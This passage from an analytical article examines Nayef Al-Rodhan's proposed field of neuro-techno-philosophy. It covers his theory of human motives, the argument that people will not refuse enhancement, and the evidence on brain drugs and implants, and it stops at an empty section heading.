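# Nayef Al-Rodhan's neuro-techno-philosophy

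## What neuro-techno-philosophy is and how it differs from neurophilosophy

Neuro-techno-philosophy is a field of inquiry that the philosopher and neuroscientist Nayef Al-Rodhan proposed in *Transdisciplinarity, neuro-techno-philosophy, and the future of philosophy*. The paper was published in the journal *Metaphilosophy*, online in November 2022 and in print in January 2023. Al-Rodhan argues that brain technologies and artificial intelligence will change what human beings are and who or what does philosophy. He thinks philosophers and scientists should work out the consequences together in advance.

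Al-Rodhan came to philosophy from medicine. He recounts in *Navigating (Living) Philosophy* (2023), a series of career essays on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that he started out as a neurosurgeon and experimental neuroscientist, training and working at the Mayo Clinic, Yale and Harvard. He now heads the geopolitics department at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, holds fellowships at Oxford and the University of London, and writes on international security as well as the mind.

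### Neurophilosophy in two senses

The word "neurophilosophy" comes from Patricia Churchland, who made it the title of a book in 1986. She rejected the insistence of philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Hilary Putnam on keeping the study of the mind apart from the study of the brain. Petrovich and Viola (2024) recount in *Mapping the philosophy and neuroscience nexus through citation analysis* that she called for a "paradigm shift" in which philosophers would pay more attention to new findings about the brain and less to older methods such as the analysis of language.

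Al-Rodhan distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of "neurophilosophy". In the narrow sense, it applies neuroscience to questions in the philosophy of mind, such as what consciousness is, what a self is, and whether the will is free. In the broad sense, which he uses himself, it includes every discipline that bears on the human mind and human nature, including psychology, biology and the social sciences, with neuroscience in the leading role. Much of the evidence he calls neurophilosophical therefore comes from outside neuroscience. When he asks whether humans are capable of altruism, for example, he draws on two sources that don't depend on any particular view of the brain: William Hamilton's biological theory of kin selection, which explains sacrifice for relatives by the survival of shared genes, and Daniel Batson's social psychology experiments on empathy.

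Al-Rodhan's treatment of moral judgment is closer to what the name suggests. David Hume held that moral judgments rest on feeling, whereas Immanuel Kant held that reason can recognize the moral law and move us to act on it. Al-Rodhan cites studies in which psychopaths responded less than other people to someone else's sadness and fear, and earlier work linking a missing reaction to distress with an inability to tell moral rules from conventions. He concludes that Hume described our moral judgments better than Kant did.

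Another standard worry about this way of arguing, also from Hume, is that facts about what people are like do not tell us what they ought to do. Al-Rodhan has three replies. First, moral and political philosophers often start from claims about human nature, which observation can support or refute. Second, if "ought" implies "can", nobody has a duty to do what human beings are unable to do, so findings about human limits reduce the number of possible duties. Third, a theory of justice that ignores psychology may fail to motivate anyone, a point he takes from John Rawls. These replies seem right, but they show only that facts can rule out a moral theory, not that facts can establish one. The second reply may also be the simplest reason to look ahead, because a drug or device that widens what people can do may widen what they ought to do.

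### The definition

In 2022 Al-Rodhan defined neuro-techno-philosophy as the joint effort of philosophers, neuroscientists and others to anticipate what "the impending transformations of subjects and theorizers" will mean for society.

The first claim is that technology changes what philosophers study. Drugs and devices that act on the brain may alter how people feel and think, so that scholars of human nature in a hundred years will be studying something substantially different. If machines come to have minds, scholars will have to study those too. The second claim is that technology changes who does philosophy. Enhanced humans, artificial agents and hybrids of the two may reason better than any living philosopher and reach answers that we cannot. Al-Rodhan infers that some conclusions of past philosophy may no longer fully apply, and that philosophers must revisit them and revise many of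 them.

Either claim could be true without the other. A pill that abolished jealousy would change the subject matter and leave philosophers exactly as clever as before; a machine that solved the problem of free will would change the theorizer and leave human nature alone. Nor does a change in the subject matter touch all of philosophy equally. An account of what makes an argument valid would presumably survive any alteration of the brain. A theory of justice that assumes people of roughly equal powers might not. Al-Rodhan offers no rule for telling which conclusions are at risk, and without one the call for revision is hard to act on. (This objection comes from no published critic.)

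Al-Rodhan says the field has three features. It is anticipatory because its practitioners study the mind as it will be, while neurophilosophers study it as it is now. It is transdisciplinary, which for him means that philosophers and scientists work on one question and each has "a certain degree of competence in the other's field". It is also non-reductive because he rejects the idea that science alone can deal with the problems these technologies bring.

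Of these, transdisciplinarity has changed most from one account to the next. The 2022 paper describes a collaboration in which people on both sides are partly trained in the other's field. A profile published the following year, Research Features' *The future of philosophy is transdisciplinary*, contrasts it with interdisciplinary work, in which colleagues from different fields combine pieces that each has made by the standards of a single field. In the profile, Al-Rodhan's view is that individual researchers should train to work across the boundary themselves. Such training would require new degrees, whereas a university could arrange the collaboration through a shared seminar.

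### Is it still philosophy?

Al-Rodhan expects critics to ask whether work so close to the laboratory still counts as philosophy. His answer starts from Moritz Schlick, the leader of the Vienna Circle, who wrote about the future of philosophy almost a century ago. Schlick thought that scientists and philosophers want to understand the same world, but that scientists look for truth by testing hypotheses against observations, while philosophers look for meaning by reflecting on actual or possible circumstances to clarify what a proposition means. He predicted that the remaining branches of philosophy would become sciences one after another, as astronomy and medicine had, and that clarifying meaning would remain an indispensable part of every science.

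Experimental philosophers, who use the techniques of social and cognitive science to study philosophical intuitions, have faced the same question of whether their work is philosophy. Joshua Knobe and Shaun Nichols say the answer is self-evident because their questions are "so obviously philosophical". Al-Rodhan's own field would pass that test too, but he suspects that critics object to the experiments, not the questions. Justin Sytsma and Wesley Buckwalter point out that Aristotle and Hume also used empirical inquiry. Al-Rodhan replies that this doesn't settle the matter, since those philosophers may have been doing science in addition to philosophy, and experimental philosophers today may be doing both too. In neuro-techno-philosophy, "scientific activity" is "optional", so a philosopher can take part without running an experiment or becoming a scientist.

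The answer keeps the field within philosophy but leaves it unable to justify its own forecasts, though again no published critic has said so. A forecast is a hypothesis about the world, so on Schlick's division it belongs to science. Al-Rodhan's case for urgency depends on the forecast that technology will make human beings substantially different within a century. A philosopher who does no science can borrow this forecast from someone who has evidence for it, or can suppose it is true and ask what would follow. Reflecting on a supposition is philosophy by Schlick's standard, but it gives no reason to believe that the change is coming.

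### Neighboring fields

Suppose surgeons can fit an implant that lets its owner recall whatever she has seen or heard. A neurophilosopher would want to know what can be learned from the device about present-day brains. If it works by reactivating particular cells, that is evidence about what remembering is. A neuroethicist would ask whether a surgeon may offer it to healthy people, who may read the recordings, and how it affects the owner's sense of self. An experimental philosopher might write two versions of a story about the owner, show them to a few hundred people and count how many judge that she is still the same person. A transhumanist would typically want her to have the implant, since transhumanism is primarily a view about what people should do with technology.

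The neuro-techno-philosopher's questions are about a world where such implants are common. Philosophers developed their accounts of personal identity, promising and forgiveness for people who forget. Would those accounts still hold if people no longer forgot? And would philosophers who could recall every argument they had ever read reach different conclusions?

Neuro-techno-philosophy differs fairly clearly from transhumanism, although its name invites confusion. In *Neuro-Techno-Philosophy*, a thread on the online discussion board the Philosophy Forum, one reply said the proposal sounded like transhumanism. The pseudonymous poster SunLoki (2025) answered that transhumanists want to use technology to improve people, whereas Al-Rodhan wants to understand what technology does to them. Studying this change does not require welcoming it, and although Al-Rodhan's theory of human motives leads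 him to believe the change is unstoppable, he is not recommending it.

Neuroethics is harder to distinguish from neuro-techno-philosophy. In *Neuroethics and AI ethics*, Salles and Farisco (2024) define it as the study of the philosophical, ethical, legal, social and cultural questions that neuroscience and its technologies raise, including questions about consciousness and the foundations of "our humanness itself". They want neuroethicists to work with AI ethicists, partly to identify and anticipate new issues, and they list agency, dignity and the line between humans and machines among the shared concerns. This program covers most of Al-Rodhan's agenda. The name "neuroethics" goes back at least to a meeting in 2002, and the field has its own societies and journals. Al-Rodhan's paper compares neuro-techno-philosophy with neurophilosophy and experimental philosophy but does not discuss neuroethics.

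Other philosophers ask similar questions under other names. In *Neurotecnologia e filosofia da neurociência*, Nahra and de Oliveira survey current and future neurotechnologies and ask how these affect personal identity and the idea of a fixed human nature. *The Mind-Technology Problem* is a volume on minds, selves and twenty-first-century artifacts.

So the claim about subject matter is not new. The claim about theorizers is less common, but Al-Rodhan credits Mark Walker and Phil Torres. Walker wrote in 2002 that philosophers might do better to create beings more capable than themselves, and Torres made a similar argument in 2020. Al-Rodhan can fairly claim the combination. One participant in the forum thread listed philosophers who draw on neuroscience and others who draw on technology, but could not think of any who focus specifically on both.

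Al-Rodhan has since changed the definition. His February 2026 article *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity* describes neuro-techno-philosophy as a framework that integrates philosophy, neuroscience, disruptive technologies and policy, and its task is now to anticipate the effects of "superintelligent and potentially sentient AI". Policy, which in 2022 was something philosophers might hope to influence, is now part of the framework. An accompanying "Transdisciplinary Philosophy Imperative" calls on scholars, engineers, policymakers and civil society to steer technological progress and shape regulation. Research Outreach's 2025 interview *Transdisciplinary philosophy* had already presented the wider approach as a way of acting in the world as well as thinking about it. The new definition no longer mentions the altered human being, who was central to the 2022 version, although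 the article still includes hybrids of human and machine. The newer version is more topical but harder to distinguish from AI ethics and AI governance, which already have many practitioners.

### Do philosophers and neuroscientists already work together?

Al-Rodhan's confidence in the project rests partly on the rise of neurophilosophy. He writes that it shows philosophy and neuroscience have collaborated productively, and gives us reason to expect that more collaboration will serve us well. Petrovich and Viola collected the best available evidence on how much exchange there has been between the two fields. They examined about 200,000 philosophy and 1.14 million neuroscience research articles, published between 1980 and 2023 in 231 philosophy journals and 321 neuroscience journals from the Web of Science, a large citation database. For each field, they computed what they call visibility,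 the share of its articles that cite at least one publication from the other field.

Until 2000, about 3% of philosophy articles cited any neuroscience. The share then rose steadily to 14.6% in 2023. Neuroscience made up a shrinking part of the database in those years, so the rise is not just due to there being more neuroscience to cite. The share of neuroscience articles that cite philosophy also rose, but only from 0.4% to 1.5%.

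Petrovich and Viola also sorted the philosophy journals into nine groups by how much their references overlap. The groups' averages over the whole period differ a great deal.

| Area of philosophy | Journals | Articles that cite neuroscience | Articles that neuroscientists cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of mind | 27 | 16.2% | 5.7% |
| Philosophy of science | 10 | 13.6% | 8.3% |
| Applied ethics | 40 | 9.8% | 5.7% |
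| History and sociology of science | 60 | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| Analytic philosophy | 33 | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Aesthetics | 8 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| Moral and social philosophy | 22 | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Religion and oriental philosophy | 13 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Logic | 18 | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Petrovich and Viola argue that there has been a successful reform, but not the revolution Churchland wanted. *Beyond the Neuro-Revolution* (2026), a commentary from the Journal of NeuroPhilosophy, also accepts that the integration of neuroscience and philosophy has been gradual and selective, although the journal has an interest in a stronger conclusion.

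The row on moral and social philosophy is awkward for Al-Rodhan because he wants neuroscience to reform theories of justice and government. In the journals where philosophers discuss such theories, 401 of 15,282 articles cite any neuroscience. Philosophers also favor the parts of neuroscience closest to psychology. Cognitive and systems neuroscience accounts for a quarter of the neuroscience articles in the sample but more than half of those that philosophers cite. Philosophers cite molecular and cellular work, which an argument from brain chemistry would need, less than its volume would suggest.

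Citation counts are an imprecise measure of how much each field uses the other. The database leaves out books, so it misses neuroscientists' citations of Churchland's 1986 volume, and it covers only 32% of the references in the philosophy journals. The counts also give a passing citation the same weight as an article-long argument, and people who publish in both fields make them harder to interpret. Al-Rodhan has called transdisciplinarity "a two-way street", but the counts would have to be very wrong for that to describe the citations between these fields. The figures support the modest premise that some philosophers regularly use neuroscience, but they don't show that neuroscientists have found much use for philosophy.

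### Reception

Independent discussion of the proposal is scarce. The most enthusiastic response is Louise Chapman's *Philosophy needs a Renaissance* (2023), in which she calls Al-Rodhan perhaps "the greatest champion of transdisciplinarity in our time" and adds that degree programs and job descriptions leave few places where anyone could acquire the training he has in mind. Chapman is chief executive of Lex Academic, whose director, Constantine Sandis, chairs the panel that awards a prize in Al-Rodhan's name, according to the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Winner of the 2025 Nayef Al-Rodhan Book Prize Announced*. This connection does not make her wrong, but it means her assessment is hardly independent.

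The 2025 forum thread is one of the few places where people with no visible stake in the idea argued about it. SunLoki, who started the thread, had found no earlier discussion of this kind. The sharpest of its 17 comments came from a scientist posting as GrahamJ, who thought neuroscience was an odd field to urge on philosophers. Al-Rodhan had argued elsewhere that power is addictive because it stimulates the release of dopamine, and had drawn lessons from this for the design of constitutions. GrahamJ doubted that facts about a small molecule could tell us how to design a constitution, and did not see what dopamine added to the argument, since psychologists can tell us that power is addictive without knowing the mechanism.

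The prize has probably brought Al-Rodhan's name to more philosophers than the paper has. It is worth £20,000 a year and goes to "the most original philosophical research that transcends academic disciplines", according to the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Nayef Al-Rodhan International Book Prize* page. The books don't have to relate to the brain. The first winner, in 2023, was Amia Srinivasan's *The Right to Sex*, as the institute announced at its *Book Prize Award Ceremony and Remarks by Professor Nayef Al-Rodhan*. Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* won in 2025.

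The judges of the 2024 Nayef Al-Rodhan book prize chose a book that challenges neurophilosophy. In *The Brain Abstracted*, Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at Edinburgh, argues that the brain is so varied and changeable that neuroscientists always work with simplifications of it. Haueis, in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, explains that she means experiments as well as mathematical models, since experimenters also work on reduced preparations such as model organisms. On her view, we learn about the brain by manipulating these simplified stand-ins, and we should not assume that the neat patterns we find in them are features of the brain itself. The University of Edinburgh's *Double nomination for PPLS philosophers* concludes that neuroscientific theories have captured only partial truths and that "neurophilosophy" is unlikely to be achieved. According to the university's announcement,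 *Philosophy lecturer wins prestigious 2024 Nayef Al-Rodhan book*, the judges praised the book for warning against underestimating the brain's complexity and so overestimating our understanding of it.

In the symposium that Haueis summarizes, Zoe Drayson disputes the argument. She replies that convoluted theories and irregular models can still give us knowledge of a world that exists independently of us, and that neuroscientists' practical aims affect how they acquire knowledge, not whether it is true. Ida Momennejad objects that Chirimuuta underestimates how entangled philosophy and science already are, since neuroscientists study personhood and their ideas about control go back to Hobbes and Bentham.

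If Chirimuuta is even partly right, her argument weakens some parts of Al-Rodhan's work more than others, though this is an inference from her book, not a published criticism of him. It does not directly affect what he takes from evolutionary biology and social psychology. It is a bigger problem for his account of motivation, which starts from research on the brain's reward system in drug addiction and extends the result to everything people strive for. A tidy reward system is the sort of pattern she would have us treat as a tool. Her argument is a bigger problem still for forecasts, because a simplification that works in the laboratory may fail for someone who has lived with an implant for twenty years. But if people can manipulate brains successfully without a true theory of them, working devices may well arrive before anyone understands what they do, and that would be a reason to start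 thinking about them early.

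## The argument that people will not refuse enhancement

Al-Rodhan infers from his theory of human nature that people will not resist enhancement technologies for long. The theory, emotional amoral egoism, holds that emotion drives people more than reason does, that they are born neither moral nor immoral, and that they ultimately pursue what they take to be their own interest. Hardly anyone has published a reply to this inference, so most of the objections below come from comparing it with his own sources and with later evidence.

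### Emotional

On emotion, Al-Rodhan relies mainly on the philosopher Jesse Prinz. Prinz holds that emotions accompany and influence moral judgments, and are both necessary and sufficient for them, because a moral judgment consists of a disposition to feel. Someone who thinks theft is wrong, for example, is disposed to feel something like anger at thieves and guilt about her own thefts. Prinz cites psychopaths, who react less to other people's distress, as evidence. In *Emotional Amoral Egoism* (2021), his book-length statement of the theory, Al-Rodhan also cites the case of "Elliot", a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. After surgery for a brain tumor, Elliot still had a high IQ but had lost much of his capacity for emotion and could no longer make decisions.

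This is good evidence that emotion matters to judgment, but not that it produces every moral judgment. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* describes a rival view on which emotion plays no part in moral judgment but motivates what people do afterwards. Elliot's case can also be used against the argument. If people cannot decide sensibly without emotion, then emotion is part of how they weigh risks, and an emotional creature may be quite capable of turning down a dangerous offer.

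### Amoral

Al-Rodhan uses "amoral" to mean that nobody is born with an understanding of good and evil, and that people's moral judgments shift with their circumstances. He does not mean that people are indifferent to right and wrong, and he thinks most have moral sensitivities. He calls the newborn mind a "predisposed tabula rasa," which is John Locke's blank slate with the addition of a powerful innate survival instinct.

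His evidence is that morally irrelevant things change people's moral judgments. In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe* (2005), Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized volunteers to feel a pang of disgust when they read one word, either "take" or "often", and to forget the instruction. The volunteers then read short stories about wrongdoing, such as a congressman taking bribes, and rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 100. Among the 45 who forgot the instruction, the average rating was 73.9 when the story contained their word and 64.7 when it did not. In a second experiment, with 63 people, the averages were closer, at 73.4 and 69.6, and the difference was statistically significant on one test but not on another. Some people in the second experiment also condemned Dan, a student who had only picked discussion topics for his student council.

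Al-Rodhan also cites Joshua Greene and colleagues, who scanned people's brains during moral judgments and found that the amount of emotional processing varied systematically. *A Neuro-Philosophy of Human Nature* (Blog of the APA, 2019) also cites research suggesting that stress makes people's moral decisions more self-centered and their behavior less generous but more trusting.

Later research has cast doubt on the disgust finding. Landy and Goodwin, in *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?* (2015), pooled 50 studies in which experimenters induced disgust unrelated to the act being judged. On average, it made judgments harsher by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the effect disappeared once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Some later replications of related experiments also failed. Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023), in *The null effect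 of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, found no effect among 498 people in Japan, but this is weak evidence because writing about a disgusting experience did not leave the participants measurably more disgusted. These results don't directly refute the hypnosis study, since hypnosis is an unusual method, but the finding was already shaky when Al-Rodhan relied on it in 2022, seven years after the meta-analysis appeared.

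Even if the result were solid, it would show little about what people are born with, because Wheatley and Haidt tested adults and did not ask where their moral sense came from. Al-Rodhan makes the missing step explicit in *Who Are We* (2015), where he argues that if morality were innate, harrowing and stable surroundings would contribute equally to a person's moral compass. But innate capacities often depend on surroundings. Children are born ready to learn a language, but a child whom nobody speaks to will not learn one. Al-Rodhan himself regards fear as genetic, although circumstances set it off. He also borrows Haidt's metaphor of reason as a rider on an emotional elephant, but Haidt argues in *The Righteous Mind* that the foundations of morality are partly innate.

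Despite using the word "amoral", Al-Rodhan also grants in the 2021 book that people have innate empathy and sympathy, though often biased towards their own group. He denies only that these amount to an inborn "moral grammar". This concession is in tension with his use of Prinz, because if moral judgments consist of emotional dispositions, and some of the relevant dispositions are inborn, then part of morality is inborn as well. He could answer that empathy is only raw material and that upbringing turns it into approval and disapproval of particular acts. That is a reasonable position, but many believers in innate morality could accept it.

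### Egoist

The case for egoism comes from evolutionary biology, beginning with Hamilton's theory of kin selection. In its usual form, Hamilton's rule is that a gene for helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the helper's loss, *b* is the relative's gain, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the gene spreads if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Robert Trivers extended the idea to strangers, arguing that helping can benefit the helper if the other person is likely to return the favor.

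Both theories explain why a tendency to help would spread, but not what the helper wants. A father who runs into a burning house for his daughter may be thinking only of her, and his genes spread just as well as if he had been thinking of them. They may spread better, since a parent who had to work out each time whether rescue was in his interest would sometimes misjudge. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argue roughly that evolution would have favored genuinely altruistic motives because they are more reliable. In one well-known laboratory experiment, Batson had volunteers watch a woman apparently receiving electric shocks and let them offer to take her place. Those who felt strong empathy tended to offer even when they could easily have left, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to stop feeling bad.

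Al-Rodhan reports both challenges fairly and says that they reopened the debate. A page later, without having answered either, he writes of "the compelling case" for self-interest as the ultimate motive. In another essay, *Socio-Neuro-Biology and Prospects for Our Collective Global Future*, he points out that egoism does not rule out cooperation. But Sober, Wilson and Batson were asking why people cooperate, and he has not shown that the reason is always selfish.

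### Five motives

Al-Rodhan argues that the brain is "pre-programmed" to feel good, and that people repeat whatever reliably produces that feeling. He calls this the sustainable neurochemical gratification principle. He says five motives, the Neuro P5, produce the feeling most powerfully: power, profit, pleasure, pride and permanency.

He notes that the Neuro P5 resemble a list Bertrand Russell gave in his 1950 Nobel lecture. Russell said that once people have the necessities of life, the politically important desires are acquisitiveness, rivalry, vanity and love of power. All of these except rivalry have an obvious counterpart in the Neuro P5. The omission matters because rivalry may be the best reason to expect enhancement to spread.

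The definitions of the five motives have also broadened. In 2019 permanency meant survival and a longer life. By 2021 it included a legacy that outlasts death, and in Research Features' *Transdisciplinary philosophy and public policy* (2023) pleasure covers the aesthetic as well as the physical. Each addition makes the list more plausible but less informative. A violinist might turn down an implant that would perfect her playing because she is proud of having learned the hard way. Her colleague might accept it because he is proud of being the best. A third player might refuse because he wants people to remember him as the last great unenhanced soloist. The theory explains the first two choices by pride and the third by permanency. If the five motives can explain every answer to the offer, we cannot use them to predict which answer most people will give.

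Al-Rodhan could fix this by saying in advance how strong each motive is and what would count as acting against all five, but he does neither. Knowing that dopamine is involved does not help, because the brain's reward system is presumably also active in someone who refuses enhancement out of pride.

### From motives to inevitability

Al-Rodhan already described the evolution of humans into transhumans as inevitable in *The Politics of Emerging Strategic Technologies*, a book from 2011. The 2022 paper refers readers to an essay of 2013, whose title, *Inevitable Transhumanism?*, still had a question mark. In *The "Sustainable History" Thesis* (2018) people "will most likely pursue" a technology that serves the five motives. A year later, in *Neurophilosophy and Transhumanism* (2019), they will do so "irresistibly and inevitably". The reasoning is much the same throughout:

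1. People pursue whatever reliably gratifies them.
2. Power, profit, pleasure, pride and permanency gratify them most strongly.
3. Enhancement promises to make all five easier to obtain.
4. So people will develop enhancement technologies and use them, whatever their ethical worries.

He concludes that Walker's option of refraining from creating superior beings will not be viable in the long run.

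The first premise has two readings. If "gratifies" means only that people are pleased to get what they want, the premise is close to a truism and is compatible with any desire, including a desire to stay as one is. If it means that people pursue a rewarding sensation, it is a substantial claim, and Al-Rodhan's own account of addiction counts against it. In the book's chapter on the neurochemistry of behavior, he writes that "to a certain extent, we are all addicts", but also that most people do not become addicted, because parts of the brain let them evaluate the consequences and decide that too much drinking, eating or gambling is a bad idea in the long run. He adds that social norms help determine what people find gratifying, which would allow a society to make refusal feel good.

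The third premise is easier to accept for pills and headbands than for implants. Al-Rodhan points to students who take Adderall to concentrate, and to the kits for stimulating the brain with a weak electric current that companies have sold since 2013, some for as little as $40, although nobody was sure that they worked. People will evidently pay for enhancement even when it might not work. But they can stop taking a pill or wearing a headband, whereas an implant requires surgery.

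People could also use enhancements without becoming transhuman. Al-Rodhan links the two by predicting a cycle in which users demand ever more powerful and invasive interventions. Drug tolerance works this way, because overstimulated nerve cells become less sensitive and the addict needs a larger dose. It is unclear why a better memory should wear off in the same way.

### Would people refuse?

The fourth premise matters most, and it does not follow from the other three. A strong temptation makes an outcome likely, other things being equal, but fear, disgust, religion, law and family disapproval can lead people to resist it.

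In a November 2021 Pew Research Center survey of about 10,000 American adults, 78% said they would not want a brain chip that let them process information much faster and more accurately. Asked about widespread use of such chips, 56% thought it would be bad for society and 13% thought it would be good. People are poor judges of what they will do once a device is safe and their colleagues have one, and opinions may have changed since the survey. Still, if enhancement were irresistible, more people would probably say they wanted it.

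People have shown restraint over heritable genome editing, which means altering an embryo so that the person it becomes can pass the change on. Biologists have had a cheap tool for editing genes, CRISPR, since 2012. Al-Rodhan's broad definitions imply that heritable editing should be very tempting, since a parent who gives a child better genes has something to be proud of and leaves a legacy. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. When Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the policies of 106 countries in 2020, they found 75 that prohibited the practice and none that explicitly permitted it.

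The example is not decisive. Embryo editing carries serious medical risks, so some of the restraint may be ordinary caution that will fade as the technique improves. By 2025, American startups were raising money to develop it. He Jiankui also did go ahead, and Al-Rodhan could say that his argument needs only one determined person.

Al-Rodhan forecasts a change in human nature within a century, which would require more than a few enthusiasts to enhance themselves. The weaker claim that some people will become transhuman is quite plausible, and surveys of the general public are irrelevant to it.

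Competition could spread enhancement from a few people to many. Al-Rodhan observes that athletes who refuse banned forms of enhancement are at a severe disadvantage against those who use them. An athlete may therefore dope unwillingly to keep her place on the team, and a lawyer or a soldier might accept an implant for the same reason. This seems a better argument that enhancement will become widespread than the one from gratification, because it applies to altruists as well as egoists and does not depend on dopamine. But people who enhance themselves only to keep up with each other have a reason to agree on a ban. Sports authorities have such bans, though they enforce them imperfectly, and some athletes still compete clean despite the disadvantage.

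### Why regulate the unstoppable?

Al-Rodhan regularly calls enhancement inevitable and calls for its regulation in the same passage. In 2018 he did both in a single sentence. In the Research Features post, he calls the emergence of enhanced humans "unstoppable", then in the next lines urges everyone involved to regulate it so that it is safe, fair and transparent.

Al-Rodhan's claim that people will not refuse enhancement is compatible with regulating it. He thinks the open questions are "when, how, and at what cost", and regulation can affect all three. Traffic laws are similarly useful even though people will drive anyway. A government that could not prevent brain implants might still decide who may sell them, what testing they need and whether the poor can have them.

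If the five motives overwhelm everyone's ethical worries, they should also overwhelm those of the legislators who would regulate enhancement, since they stand to gain power and profit from it. In the Blog of the APA essay, Al-Rodhan answers that accountable institutions with checks and balances can restrain these motives, as they restrain rulers who would otherwise cling to power. This is believable, but such institutions might also restrain the makers and buyers of implants. If they can decide when enhancement arrives, they may be able to keep delaying it. Unless Al-Rodhan can explain why the delay must end, he has not shown that enhancement is a matter of "when" rather than "if".

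His recent essays leave more room for choice. In *Transhumanism and enhanced longevity risks a new age of inequality* (2025), he calls the five motives "evolutionary predispositions" and asks what kind of future people will choose to build with transhumanism. A month later, introducing *Homo HURAQUS 2050* (2025), about the hybrid beings he imagines for mid-century, he wrote that humanity may be the last species "with the opportunity to choose a different path".

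## How brain drugs and devices may change thought, identity and agency

In several short essays between 2018 and 2020, Al-Rodhan considered how enhancement would affect people if, as he predicts, most eventually accept it. He grants that current drugs do little to improve people's thinking, but argues that drugs and devices together threaten their identity and their control over their own lives. Philosophers have debated these issues at length without discussing his essays, so the objections below don't come from his published critics unless a name is given.

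### How interfaces read and write

A brain-computer interface can read from the brain, write to it, or both. Interfaces that read use electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull to pick up the electrical activity of nerve cells. A program learns which patterns go with, say, an attempt to move the right hand, and turns each new pattern into a command for a cursor or a robotic arm. Interfaces that write use electrodes to deliver small pulses of current that change how nearby cells behave. The most familiar example is the cochlear implant, which turns sound into pulses on the auditory nerve. About 400,000 people wore one, according to *A Neurophilosophy of Governance of Artificial Intelligence and Brain-Computer Interface* (Al-Rodhan, 2020).

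Deep brain stimulation also writes to the brain. A surgeon places electrodes in the brain and connects them to a stimulator in the chest, usually to treat Parkinson's disease. A conventional stimulator delivers the same pulses all day, however bad the symptoms are. A closed-loop system also reads from the brain. It records a signal that goes with the symptoms, adjusts the current, and records again to measure the effect. American regulators approved a closed-loop stimulator for Parkinson's disease in 2025. Al-Rodhan worries most about closed-loop systems with machine learning, in which the software learns for itself when to intervene. He compares this to putting a decision-making device into someone's brain.

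### Do they improve thinking?

In his 2018 essay *Free Will in the Age of Neuromodulation*, Al-Rodhan grants that "smart pills" such as Adderall mostly lift a healthy person's mood and motivation. A dull task feels easier, and the user mistakes the feeling for better thinking. In *The Runaway Train of Cognitive Enhancement* (Scientific American, 2019), he adds that over-the-counter supplements have a negligible effect on intellect, although 30% of Americans said they had used one in 2017.

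Later research mostly supports him. In a 2023 trial, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy adults either a placebo or one of three prescription stimulants, and asked them to pick the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack. On the drugs, people worked longer and tried more combinations, but chose them less well and ended up with slightly less valuable knapsacks. A 2020 meta-analysis by Carl Roberts and colleagues is a little more favorable to the drugs. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved healthy adults' performance by about a fifth of a standard deviation and modafinil by about an eighth, while amphetamine had no reliable effect.

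Electrical stimulation through the scalp has had mixed results. When Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions of direct current in 2015, they found no reliable effect on healthy adults' cognition. In 2022 Shrey Grover and colleagues stimulated people aged 65 to 88 with alternating current for 20 minutes on four consecutive days, and the participants' memory for lists of words was still better a month later.

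The most relevant experiment with implants used closed-loop stimulation. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues worked with 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They trained a program to recognize the brain activity that tended to precede forgetting a word, and it stimulated the temporal cortex only when that activity appeared. Recall improved by about 15%. But many people with epilepsy have poor memories, so stimulation that helps them may not help anyone else.

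As of 2026, some paralyzed people use brain implants to control cursors and robotic arms. In 2024, researchers in California reported that an implant had turned a paralyzed man's attempts to speak into text with about 97% accuracy. Miao (2026) lists epilepsy, major depression, chronic pain and movement disorders as conditions that doctors treat with closed-loop systems, but describes the enhancement of healthy people as exploratory. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) also discusses enhancement by implant as a prospect. So far, these technologies change how healthy people feel more than how well they think.

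### Authenticity

In 1974 Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that would give them any experience they wanted without their knowing it was unreal. He thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had done them. Al-Rodhan applies this argument to smart pills. Because the pills improve mood more than thought, he regards taking them as a kind of hedonism, and he fears that an activity loses value when a drug supplies the motive for it.

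The comparison with Nozick's experience machine is weak, because a student who takes Adderall and reads Kant has really read Kant. Nozick also described a "transformation machine", which would turn people into the sort of person they wanted to be. This device is much closer to enhancement, but Al-Rodhan does not mention it. Nozick noted that some would consider using it cheating, but replied that the new person would still have obstacles to overcome. He also asked whether this new starting point would be any less deserved than one owed to genes and upbringing.

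The point about motives does not depend on the machine. Someone who learns Greek only because a pill makes studying pleasant may well stop when the prescription runs out. But Al-Rodhan also says that these drugs can make the task itself enjoyable, and a person who enjoys Greek is studying it for its own sake, even if a drug caused the enjoyment.

In his 2019 essay on transhumanism, Al-Rodhan discusses a dispute over authenticity, or how far a person's feelings, motives and choices are their own. Carl Elliott holds that Americans have two competing ideals. One is to create yourself, with few limits, and the other is to be true to yourself, which includes not forgetting where you came from. Elliott thinks enhancement interferes with these ideals because it alters traits that make people who they are. David DeGrazia asks what is wrong with altering such traits if the person freely agrees. He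 finds the idea of an inviolable "true" self romantic, and points out that people already change how they think, decide and communicate through ordinary choices.

Al-Rodhan answers that both sides neglect the desire for gratification, which he expects to drive people to excess. This is more a worry about self-control than about authenticity, but he could have used it against DeGrazia by arguing that if the desire is that strong, perhaps nobody freely agrees to enhancement. But the same argument would apply to careers and spouses, which people also choose partly for gratification, and we usually still consider those choices their own.

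### Useful unpleasantness

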